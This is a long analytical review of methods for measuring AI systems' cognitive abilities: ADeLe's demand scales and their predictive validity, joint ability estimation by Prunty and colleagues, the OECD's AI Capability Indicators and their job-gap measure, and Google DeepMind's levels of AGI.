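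A system's strength in one ability can also distort its score for another. A question about how long the sun stays up in Oslo at midsummer might be rated level 4 for spatio-physical reasoning, because the solver has to picture the tilt of the Earth. A system that has read the answer can give it without picturing anything, but its success still counts as spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice, where either ability is enough.

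The rule also treats an item that is hard in every way like an item that is hard in only one. For example, two tests might each have two kinds of item at level 5 for logical reasoning. The first kind is at level 2 or below on every other demand, and a system gets 60% of them right. The second kind is at level 5 on every demand, and the system gets 20% right. If four fifths of the level 5 items on one test are of the first kind, the system's success rate on those items is 52% and its ability score is slightly above 5. If only one fifth are of the first kind on the other test, its success rate is 28% and its score is well below 5. Both tests have the same number of items at each level of logical reasoning, so the difference in score comes entirely from the other demands.

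Zhou and colleagues concede that their selection makes the results depend on how the dimensions are correlated in the battery, and that the estimates may be poorly calibrated when items are far from pure. Their claim that ability is "invariant to the task distribution" therefore holds when the number of items at each level changes, as in tests A and B, but not when the items' other demands change.

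Failures unrelated to difficulty also distort ability scores on every dimension. Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two early OpenAI models not trained to follow instructions, often repeated the question instead of answering it. If the system in the worked example spoiled 30% of its answers this way, its success rate would fall to 50% at about level 3.2 instead of level 4. Some psychometric models have an extra parameter for inattention, but the ADeLe curve has none.

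Guessing raises scores. If the same system guessed among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, its success rate would be 42% instead of 23% at level 5, and would fall to 50% at about level 4.6. Zhou and colleagues leave out the usual guessing parameter because they have a separate dimension for unguessability. But the ability calculation doesn't use that dimension, so a system will look better if it is tested mainly on multiple-choice questions than if it is tested on open-ended ones.

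### Estimating all the abilities together

One remedy is to use every item and estimate all the abilities at once. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) does this for six AI systems, with a new battery of 19,535 items. The method still needs only one system's results. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on ADeLe.

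For each item, the program calculates the system's margin on every dimension the item requires, which is the ability minus the demand. It then combines the margins into the log odds of success. The way it combines them depends on a setting, τ, that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

log odds = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

α is a constant for the whole system. When τ is close to zero, this is almost a plain average of the margins, so a strength on one dimension fully offsets a weakness on another. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin matters.

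The table applies the formula to two invented items, with α set to zero. On the first item, the system is one level below what the item requires on one dimension and three levels above on the other three. On the second, it is one level below on all four.

| Setting | Hard in one way (−1, +3, +3, +3) | Hard in every way (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| τ near 0 | 88% | 27% |
| τ = 1 | 58% | 27% |
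| τ very large | 27% | 27% |

The two items now get different predictions unless τ is very large. The method can also handle the insurance problem. If a system passes hard comprehension items that don't involve arithmetic but fails those that do, the best explanation is that its quantitative reasoning is weak.

The right setting is an empirical question, and Zhou and colleagues have some evidence on it. They predicted success by averaging a system's chances on the separate dimensions. A plain average gave an AUROC of 0.741. Giving low chances somewhat more weight raised it to 0.757, but giving them still more weight lowered it to 0.738. In real tasks, then, strength on one dimension seems to partly make up for weakness on another, though the differences in AUROC are small. Prunty and colleagues choose τ by simulating systems with known abilities and checking how well the method recovers them.

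Estimating everything together also has drawbacks. One system's results can't show whether it fails because it is weak on a dimension or because that dimension matters more than the others, so Prunty and colleagues assume that all dimensions matter equally and fix the steepness at 1. The method also needs items that separate the dimensions. They started with 18 abilities and dropped two because the models that rated the items, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, didn't agree on them. Ratings for many of the other 16 rose and fell together across the items, so the team merged the 16 into eight. Their profiles are therefore much less detailed than ADeLe's.

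The results include an uncertainty range for each ability, which the ADeLe profiles lack. The range widens when few items test a dimension or when two dimensions nearly always appear together, so readers can see that the score is poorly supported.

This battery still has a ceiling, and it is lower. After Prunty and colleagues averaged the two raters' levels and merged the abilities, no items were at level 5 on any dimension and few were at level 4. For language, 97% of the items were at level 1 or 2. The program also assumes in advance that each ability is around level 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a system answers nearly everything correctly, that assumption strongly influences its score, much as the fixed point at level 20 does in ADeLe.

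## Testing whether the scale is valid

People can agree closely about something and still be wrong. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which mental abilities their work requires. For each of their main activities, such as problem solving, respondents picked five abilities from a list of 18 and divided 100 points among them. Respondents from partner companies and those from an online panel agreed about as closely as two random halves of one group would. Both groups seldom picked metacognition or spatial reasoning. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people don't notice themselves using these abilities because so much thinking is automatic. If so, surveying more people would not correct the error.

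Demand ratings could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that human raters and GPT-4o both judge how hard a question looks in general, then adjust that impression slightly for each of the 18 scales. They would agree with each other, and their ratings would help predict which questions AI systems get wrong. But an ability profile would mostly repeat one number under 18 names. To show that a scale is valid, researchers need evidence that rules out explanations like this one.

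### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards* for test designers divide validity evidence into five kinds. Each raises a different question about an AI ability scale.

| Kind of evidence | Question for an AI ability scale |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole ability, at every level, and little else? |
| Response processes | Do systems use the named ability to solve the items? |
| Internal structure | Do systems fail more often at higher levels, and do different scales behave differently? |
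| Relations to other measures | Do the scores predict success elsewhere, and match other tests of the same ability better than tests of other abilities? |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on the scores? |

Experts usually judge a test's content by comparing its items with the definition of the ability. Zhou and colleagues took ADeLe's items mainly from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences, to represent the benchmarks that researchers use. The battery therefore covers an ability well only if benchmark designers were interested in it. It has many items on science and mathematics, but few on other people's beliefs and intentions.

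Response processes are harder to check in a machine than in a person, who can explain their reasoning. Prunty and colleagues point out that a model may pass a test of mind modelling by matching patterns from similar tests in its training data. They also note that programmers rely heavily on planning, while AI systems often write code by statistical pattern matching. A rater could therefore be right that a programming task demands planning from people, but a model's success on it could still be weak evidence that the model can plan.

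To test internal structure, Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation between success and demand level on the items where a dimension is dominant. The correlation is stronger than −0.25 on 14 of the 18 scales. It is weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge, and social sciences and humanities, and it is positive for spatio-physical reasoning, where it should be negative. They attribute this to the benchmarks' low demands on these four dimensions, and argue against dropping them. That is reasonable, but these scales still have little evidence in their favour. Even on the other 14, the same pattern could appear if the levels reflected only a general sense of how difficult each item is.

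Evidence about the consequences of using the scores has to come from people who use them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using predictions to send each question to the most suitable model, or to refuse questions a model is likely to get wrong. A company could test this by comparing the number of harmful mistakes with and without the predictions. Prunty and colleagues are more cautious about their scores for matching AI systems to office work. They recommend using the scores to choose which applications to pilot, but not to replace the pilot.

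Most of the published evidence for ADeLe concerns relations to other measures, and in particular whether the ratings predict success.

### Predicting individual successes and failures

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, all from before mid-2025. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% of ADeLe's items right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. Each model's assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and doesn't use the text of the question. One tree might split items by whether they are above level 3 for formal sciences, then by whether they are hard to guess, and so on until it reaches a prediction.

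It is compared with two other predictors, both of which use the question's text. The first is another random forest, whose input is the average of the GloVe embeddings of the question's words. GloVe embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words based on which other words tend to appear near them. The second is Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly.

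Zhou and colleagues tested all three in three settings. For familiar tasks, they trained on nine tenths of the items and predicted the rest, so the training data included similar questions from the same sources. For new tasks, they left whole tasks out of the training data, and for new benchmarks, they left out whole benchmarks. The last setting is closest to using a model for something nobody has tested it on.

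The table gives calibration error in brackets after the AUROC. To calculate it, researchers group items by their predicted chance of success and compare each group's prediction with its actual success rate. If a model gets 60% of the items right in a group with a predicted chance of 70%, the gap is 0.10. Calibration error is the average gap, so lower is better. Both measures are weighted averages over the 15 models, as before.

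| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.747 (0.038) |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

(The rivals' results and the 0.011 are from the preprint. The other results for the ratings are from the *Nature* version and are almost identical to the preprint's.)

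On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separates successes from failures as well as the ratings do, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it predicted. The forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed. The ratings have a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the chances of success predicted from them are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

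The GloVe forest does worse than guessing on new benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-405B its AUROC is 0.39, so it tends to give higher chances of success to items the model fails than to items it passes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rival predictors overfit to spurious features. For example, a forest might learn that questions full of chemical names are hard, then be tested on a benchmark of easy chemistry questions. A statistical artefact may also contribute. Leaving out an easy benchmark makes the training items harder on average, so a forest that has learned nothing useful will underestimate the model's chances on the easy items left out. If the researchers pooled predictions across benchmarks, this would push the forest's AUROC below 0.5.

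In a summary for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and presents this as success on unfamiliar tasks. The figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which is 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models. On new benchmarks, it is 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the percentage of predictions that are correct. Predicting that o1 would get every item right would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

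### Why new benchmarks are harder to predict

The drop on new benchmarks occurs mainly in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. o1's AUROC falls from 0.81 on new tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's falls only from 0.85 to 0.83. The drop matters because reasoning models are closer to the systems people use now.

Zhou and colleagues give two main reasons for the drop. ADeLe has only 20 benchmarks, and many of them cover different combinations of demands. If only one benchmark contains items that are high in chemistry and low in everything else, leaving it out means the forest is trained without any such items. The battery also has too few very hard items to show where the best models fail, and too few items easy enough for weak models.

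Zhou and colleagues expect that training data covering the space of demands more evenly would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks. That may be too optimistic, because the forest could be predicting familiar tasks well partly by recognising benchmarks. An item's 19 ratings together can reveal which benchmark it came from. If nearly all items with a certain pattern of ratings come from one chemistry benchmark, the forest can learn the model's average score on that benchmark and predict it for every such item. This would raise the AUROC for familiar tasks without helping on new benchmarks, however well the training data covered the demands.

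A simple check would be to predict success on each item from the model's average score on that item's benchmark. Zhou and colleagues do compare their method with average accuracy, but they use a single average for all items, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers could also calculate the AUROC within each benchmark, where knowing the benchmark's average doesn't help. This would directly address the work's motivating problem of predicting success on individual items within a benchmark.

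Randomness in a model's performance also limits how well any method can predict it. If a model has a 60% chance of success on every item, nobody can predict which items it will fail, so the best possible AUROC is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues list several sources of such randomness, including lucky guesses, models that give different answers to the same prompt, and sensitivity to small changes in wording. They add that mistakes in grading and rating make the method look worse than it is. They are probably right, but the size of the effect is unclear. Running each model several times on the same items would show how much of the remaining error comes from the model's inconsistency.

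### Simpler predictors

The 18 scales beat GloVe and a fine-tuned Llama, but a simpler rating system might have done so too. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same items in other ways and trained random forests on the results.

One alternative was to ask GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Another was a written rubric for general difficulty. Other alternatives tried were Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels from knowledge to evaluation, and Miller and Tang's categories.

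The captions for two of the results tables seem to be swapped. The table labelled as new benchmarks compares its results with an ADeLe score of 0.811, which is the score for new tasks, and the table labelled as new tasks uses 0.747, the score for new benchmarks. The numbers below correct for this.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
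| Bloom's taxonomy and the difficulty question | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's categories and the difficulty question | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| The three extraneous dimensions | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The difficulty question alone | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| The general difficulty rubric | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang's categories | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

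The full set of 19 ratings does best in every setting. Its lead over the single difficulty question is 0.11 on familiar tasks, which is large for a difference in AUROC, and 0.05 on new benchmarks. Guessing would score 0.5, and the difficulty question's improvement over that is about two thirds of the full set's on familiar tasks and about four fifths on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the difficulty question also does slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama, which scored 0.692.

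On new benchmarks, the single difficulty question predicts the performance of two reasoning models slightly better than all 19 ratings do. It scores 0.703 against 0.691 for the distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, and 0.710 against 0.703 for the one with 32 billion. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they give no sign that the separate scales add anything to a general impression of difficulty when predicting these two models on new benchmarks.

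The difficulty question also has a calibration error of only 0.001 on familiar tasks, far lower than that of the full set. Good calibration is easy to achieve here because the question has only five possible answers, so the forest has to learn just five success rates, each from a large number of items.

The result for the three extraneous dimensions is surprising at first, because atypicality, volume and unguessability are not supposed to be abilities. Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence that benchmarks contain many items that are hard or easy for the wrong reasons. That may be partly true, but atypicality and volume correlate highly with the cognitive demands, so they can also serve as proxies for real abilities.

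The evaluation lacks a useful control, in which GPT-4o would rate every item from 0 to 5 on the same 18 abilities using only their names, without level descriptions or anchor examples. If those ratings predicted equally well, the rubrics would need a justification other than prediction. We can't assume that the rubrics improve prediction, because the plain difficulty question predicted better than the written difficulty rubric in all three settings.

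### What good predictions leave open

The prediction study shows that the ratings help predict which items a model will get right, and that some of this predictive power carries over to new benchmarks. It doesn't show that each scale measures the ability it is named after.

If someone swapped the labels on two columns of ratings, so that every level for logical reasoning appeared under "natural sciences" and vice versa, the random forest would make the same predictions, because it uses only the numbers. The levels don't have to be in the right order either. If items at level 4 were easier than items at level 3, the forest could learn that.

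Ratings can be useful for prediction even when people wouldn't recognise them as ratings of the named ability. With ratings from Llama-3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o, the AUROC is still 0.803 on familiar tasks and 0.714 on new benchmarks, although Llama's ratings for formal sciences agree rather poorly with the human consensus.

Logistic regression is less flexible than a random forest because it gives each scale one weight, so going up a level on that scale always changes the log odds of success by the same amount. If the levels are evenly spaced and the demands simply add up, it should do about as well as the forest. On new benchmarks, it matches the forest for GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 0.776, and scores 0.012 lower for GPT-4o, at 0.814. For o1, however, it falls to 0.607, compared with the forest's 0.710, and it drops nearly as far for the larger distilled DeepSeek models.

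Zhou and colleagues point out that the simple form of logistic regression they used can't represent curved relationships or combinations of demands. But this doesn't explain why the method fails mainly for reasoning models. One possible reason is that o1 gets only about 2,500 of the 16,108 items wrong. If many of those failures come from a few benchmarks, the weights will partly reflect those benchmarks' peculiarities and will be misleading elsewhere.

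A more direct test is to use the scales as their designers intended, by comparing a system's abilities with an item's demands. Zhou and colleagues wrote a formula that does this without training a forest. For each dimension, it subtracts the demand level from the ability and converts the difference into a chance of success, p, using a logistic curve. It then adds the chance of guessing correctly, g, and combines all 19 numbers:

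chance of success = [(p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + p₁₈ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

The setting r controls how much the lowest numbers count. With r = 1, the formula is the plain average mentioned earlier. The best setting, r = 0.25, reached an AUROC of 0.757. The same formula did worse with Bloom's taxonomy (0.700 at best) and with Miller and Tang's categories (0.671).

The formula beats the forest that used only the difficulty question by less than 0.03. This modest gain is the most relevant result for anyone who wants to explain failures by looking at a profile. Zhou and colleagues don't describe holding back any items for this test, so they probably estimated the abilities from the same answers that the formula predicts. The overlap can't have helped much, though, since 18 ability scores can hardly encode 16,108 answers.

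The formula may be part of the problem. It uses the same steepness for every scale, although the real curves differ. It also treats the chance of guessing correctly as if it were one more demand to meet, which limits its predictions for open-ended questions. Suppose a system is certain to meet all 18 demands of a question that nobody could guess. Every p is then 1 and g is 0, so with r = 0.25 the formula gives (18/19)⁴, or 81%, which is the highest chance of success it can predict for such a question. This probably contributes to its average calibration error of 0.106, about ten times the forest's on familiar tasks. A formula in which guessing only helped when the system lacked an ability would test the scales more fairly.

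There is some evidence that the scales measure different things. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while scores for reasoning and abstraction rise in models trained to write out their steps. Most people would expect this pattern from the scales' names, and it would not appear if all 18 scales measured the same general difficulty. Mind-modelling scores also rose in the reasoning models, which surprised Zhou and colleagues. Working through a problem step by step may help a model keep track of who knows what, or many of the mind-modelling items may be logic puzzles about people, in which case the scale partly measures logical reasoning. The result is based on only about 300 items, too few to settle the question.

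### Stronger tests

The clearest test of what a scale measures is to change one demand and keep the others fixed. For example, adding irrelevant text to a science question should raise only the question's attention level, while replacing a famous discovery with an obscure one should raise only its knowledge level. If the profiles are right, the extra text should lower performance more in systems with weak attention, and the obscure discovery should lower it more in systems with little knowledge.

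Such a test does not have to be large. Under the logistic curve used earlier, a system with an ability of 4.3 should succeed on 79% of items at level 3 and 57% at level 4. With 100 items at each level, this 22-percentage-point difference would be more than three times its standard error. Detecting smaller effects, or comparing how several systems respond, would require more items.

Existing sets of easy and hard questions are a poor substitute because several demands usually rise together. The hard problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics questions, require more logical reasoning than the easy ones, but also more abstraction and metacognition. Zhou and colleagues mention work that comes closer, in which other researchers paraphrased problems or added context and answer choices. Those changes would mainly affect comprehension and attention, so researchers would have to design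 similar changes for the other scales.

Another test would compare ADeLe scores with separate tests of the same abilities. A model's score for logical reasoning should predict its results on a new logic test better than its score for natural sciences does. This is hard to check with 15 models whose abilities mostly rise together, because almost any score will rank them in roughly the same order. Models with uneven profiles, such as small models that reason well but know little, would make a better test.

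Several teams reused the method in 2026. Romero and colleagues compared demand levels with human success rates, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added propensities, and Prunty and colleagues applied the method to a new set of abilities and newer models. All three teams include people who worked on ADeLe, so their papers are extensions rather than independent replications.

The simulated systems that Prunty and colleagues used to choose τ also provided a useful check on their ability estimates. Across 20 systems, the correlation between true and estimated abilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 on the eight dimensions. But this result depended on an assumption about α, the constant in their formula. When each system had its own α, the estimates still matched its relative strengths and weaknesses, but the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12, compared with 0.98 when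 all the systems shared one α.

So the answers alone can show that a system is better at language than at planning, but they can show how able it is overall only if researchers assume something about the constant. Prunty and colleagues also point out that they used the same model to create the answers and to analyse them. The check shows that their method works if its assumptions are true, but real systems may not follow them.

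A team with no connection to ADeLe could try to replicate its results on benchmarks published after the paper. The team would rate the items and publish its predictions before running any models, so that it couldn't adjust the method after seeing the results. It could also test the difficulty question as a baseline, since that is the simplest alternative the scales need to outperform.

The test should use current systems, including AI agents as well as chatbots that answer one question at a time. Prunty and colleagues included newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but tested them without the tools and external memory that agents use. They note that a program that tracks what is happening in the background can make up for a model's weakness at remembering objects it can't see.

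Tools also complicate demand levels. Adding up 500 invoices takes a lot of careful arithmetic for a model working alone, but a model with a spreadsheet only has to enter the right formula. Raters could rate the task without tools and count the spreadsheet as part of the system's ability, or they could lower the demand level whenever a spreadsheet is available. Under the second option, the same task would have different levels for different systems, and the scale would lose one of its main advantages. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without tools would test the first option. If it works, the measured abilities should rise on the dimensions that the tools support, and the new profile should predict success on other tasks with the same tools.

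## Rating whole AI systems against level descriptions

Tools complicate ratings less if people rate the whole system instead of its tasks. Experts read the evidence about an AI system, including its tools, and pick the level description that fits. They don't need test items, so they can rate abilities that a written test can't measure, such as folding laundry.

The main example comes from the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that also runs PISA. In June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts, it published a trial version of nine "AI Capability Indicators". Each is a five-level scale on which level 5 matches the full human ability. The experts' ratings describe AI as it was in November 2024.

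| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for half of the roughly 40 usual kinds of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems, since few benchmarks exist |
| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems for each level |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks with a demand level for each question |
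| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | What the design of each system allows it to store and learn |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews |

### How the experts built the scales

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales with the OECD. Level 1 covers problems that AI had already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 represents the complete human ability. Each level in between is meant to mark a qualitative breakthrough rather than just a better score. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably.

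All nine ratings were 2 or 3, which the OECD describes as an indirect consequence of this method. The steps AI has already taken are at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones are at the top. If someone had made a problem-solving scale this way in 1990, beating the world chess champion would probably have been near the top, and AI would still have been at level 2 or 3. So a rating of 2 doesn't mean AI is two fifths of the way to human ability.

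The vision scale is the best documented. Its three authors started with a database of more than 600 computer vision applications and chose 120 that did their task fairly robustly. They put half of these at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also collected ratings of 32 component abilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, from their own reading, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. About a third of the abilities were at level 2 and a few were at level 4. The authors concluded that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance.

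The two sets of results support the same conclusion, but they aren't fully independent, because the same authors judged the applications and contributed to the ability ratings. ChatGPT is also an odd choice as a source of corroboration, since it was trained on much the same computer vision literature that the authors read.

Much less evidence was available for other scales. For manipulation, Elena Messina found no benchmark that fully covers level 4 or 5. This matters less for the current rating of 2 than for future ratings. If a robot reached level 4, there would be no standard test to confirm it, and the experts would have to decide from demonstrations and individual studies.

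In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed either the whole framework or a single scale. The OECD says their comments helped refine the scales, but its main report doesn't list the changes. According to that report, some abilities still lack formal tests, the scales overlap, and they don't account properly for groups of AI systems working together. A companion technical report includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which the trial version leaves out.

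Another acknowledged problem is that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. One level 5 task is to write an autobiography that becomes an acclaimed international bestseller. On the metacognition scale, by contrast, the level 5 example is to find a computer file whose name has something to do with an eclipse and email it to someone named Jason. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, but hardly any human would reach level 5 on every scale.

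### The language scale, level by level

The language scale combines language quality, the media a system can handle (such as text and speech), the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. The table shortens the descriptions.

| Level | Language, knowledge and reasoning | Media and languages | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, with no knowledge or reasoning | Text in one language | People write the rules | Keyword search |
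| 2 | Correct grammar, basic problem solving, knowledge from one body of text | Two media, the best-documented languages | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Analysing the grammar of a sentence |
| 3 | Reliably correct meaning, some logic and social reasoning, knowledge from several bodies of text | Most media, a variety of languages | Fine-tuning | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Takes context into account, with knowledge on the scale of the web | All media, many languages, including some with little written material | Continuous learning without a major redesign | Dialogue |
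| 5 | Style, tone and humour, critical thinking, real-time knowledge | Any language, from a small sample | Lifelong learning | Describing a video |

The experts based their language rating on models like GPT-4o. According to the OECD, these models had broad knowledge of the world, worked in many languages and improved through fine-tuning, but they reasoned poorly, hallucinated and couldn't learn during use. The experts therefore placed them at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and the published rating is 3.

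This is hard to reconcile with the level descriptions. Dialogue is a typical task at level 4, and it was what ChatGPT was best known for. But level 3 requires "reliably" correct meaning, and a model that makes things up doesn't meet that requirement. GPT-4o seems to have met some of level 4 while missing some of level 3, so no single level would describe it accurately.

The OECD gives experts two different rules for such cases. Its overview requires "most aspects" of a level, while its chapter on method states that AI rated at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, although a specific system may lack some. Language models reach level 3 under the "most" rule but would drop to level 2 under the "all" rule on the same evidence. That is a large difference because all nine ratings are within one level of each other.

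Neither rule includes a success rate. A system has to perform "consistently and reliably", but one expert might take this to mean 80% of the time and another 99%. The vision paper places three applications at level 4, while the OECD's experts judged that performance at that level was not yet reliable enough. The experts may well be right, but nobody can check this without knowing what success rate counts as reliable enough. ADeLe does specify a threshold, 50%, though this is low for most practical purposes.

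A simple improvement would be to publish a level for each of the six parts. The problem-solving scale partly does this. It places language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language and at about level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve.

### Different machines behind one rating

The problem-solving rating of 2 comes from older symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules and are better than people at narrow tasks like planning deliveries. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a blog post about the launch, gives language models a 1 on this scale. On creativity, the top system is AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in chess and other games, while language models get a 2. For social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both get a 2, because GPT-4o has a good social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems.

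The nine ratings aren't an ability profile in the sense used for ADeLe, because no single machine has all nine. They still work for describing the state of the field, which is what the OECD intends. They are less suited to judging whether AI could do a job, since most jobs need several abilities at once, and a system like AlphaZero can produce a surprising idea but can't explain it.

The levels also mean different things on different scales, as in their treatment of hallucination, where a language model makes up false information. The knowledge scale places a fix at level 5. The language scale puts critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is and accepts that the scales may need harmonising. Until then, a 3 for language and a 2 for metacognition don't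 show that AI is better at language.

### Whether the experts agree

The OECD's main report gives no measure of agreement between its experts on any scale. One person wrote the manipulation scale, and another wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Peer reviewers read the drafts, but commenting on a proposed rating isn't the same as giving an independent one. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its judgements.

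Agreement in this kind of work can be modest, even when raters judge something much narrower than all of human language. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate particular work tasks, with at least two rating each task independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54, so the experts disagreed a bit less than half as much as chance would predict. The study also used extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together. If the researchers calculated alpha after those reviews, the experts' first ratings agreed even less.

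Measuring how well the OECD's experts agree would be inexpensive. Ten of them could read the same evidence and independently give a rating on each scale before any discussion. The r_WG index suits this design, but it would be high even if every expert chose 2 or 3 out of habit. A better study would have the experts rate a range of systems, such as Apple's Siri, AIBO, GPT-4o and the latest models, to test whether their ratings distinguish between the systems.

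The OECD might be able to use a panel of experts for this. It planned to recruit the panel in 2025 and survey its members monthly from 2026 about abilities that public benchmarks don't cover, following the model of a University of Chicago panel of economists.

### Ratings from 2024 and jobs in 2026

The OECD promised to update the scales in early 2026 and left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 for that edition. These models directly addressed poor analytical reasoning, one of the main reasons for the language rating. In mid-2026, the web page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured a new measure for occupations but no new ratings. Since the launch, researchers have been able to submit benchmarks to an online repository for the OECD and its experts to consider.

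The new measure, published in May 2026, compares what jobs require with what AI can do. ADeLe makes a similar comparison, but with test items instead of jobs. In an early illustration, the OECD judged that adapting lessons to the needs of different pupils, a task from the O\*NET database, requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings are two levels too low in language and problem solving, and three too low in social interaction. The OECD calls these judgements tentative.

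The full measure covers about 900 occupations and all nine scales. The results are "capability gaps", where a low number means that AI is close to what the job needs. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports these averages for groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
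| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Teaching | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The gap on any one scale can be at most three levels, when a job needs a 5 and AI has a 2, so a gap of 6.4 must combine several scales. Adding up the shortfalls would treat one level of manipulation as equal to one level of language, and the treatment of hallucination already shows that levels on different scales aren't equivalent. The broad order still seems believable, since few people would be surprised that data entry is closer to automation than social work, but the exact gaps are less trustworthy.

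The age of the ratings probably matters more. If the measure uses the 2024 ratings, its "current AI" is AI from before reasoning models. According to InvestmentNews, an advance of one level in AI's cognitive abilities would extend exposure beyond clerical work into computing, business, finance and parts of management. New ratings could easily be one level higher.

The OECD presents the gap as a measure of potential exposure and stresses that the effects on jobs will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices. It considers the indicators too broad to evaluate a specific AI application. A zero gap for bookkeeping clerks is a reason to look at bookkeeping more closely, but an employer would still have to test the software.

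### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed an earlier scale for whole systems. The scale rates how well a system performs compared with people and whether it is narrow or general. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. AlphaZero could be rated superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot general but only emerging.

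Percentiles depend on someone's choice of which tasks to test and which people to compare with, even though they look more precise than the OECD's descriptions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also objects that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. This creates a conflict of interest if the laboratory grades its own products.

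Dividing systems into narrow and general is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

Later proposals rely more on tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris, divide thinking into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An independent body would check the tasks and results. A system's profile would show the percentage of people it beats on each faculty.

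This would settle several of the arguments about the OECD's ratings, because the comparison group is explicit and the same for every faculty, and no expert has to decide whether a system meets most of a level description. Burnell and colleagues also ask for a measure of uncertainty around every score.

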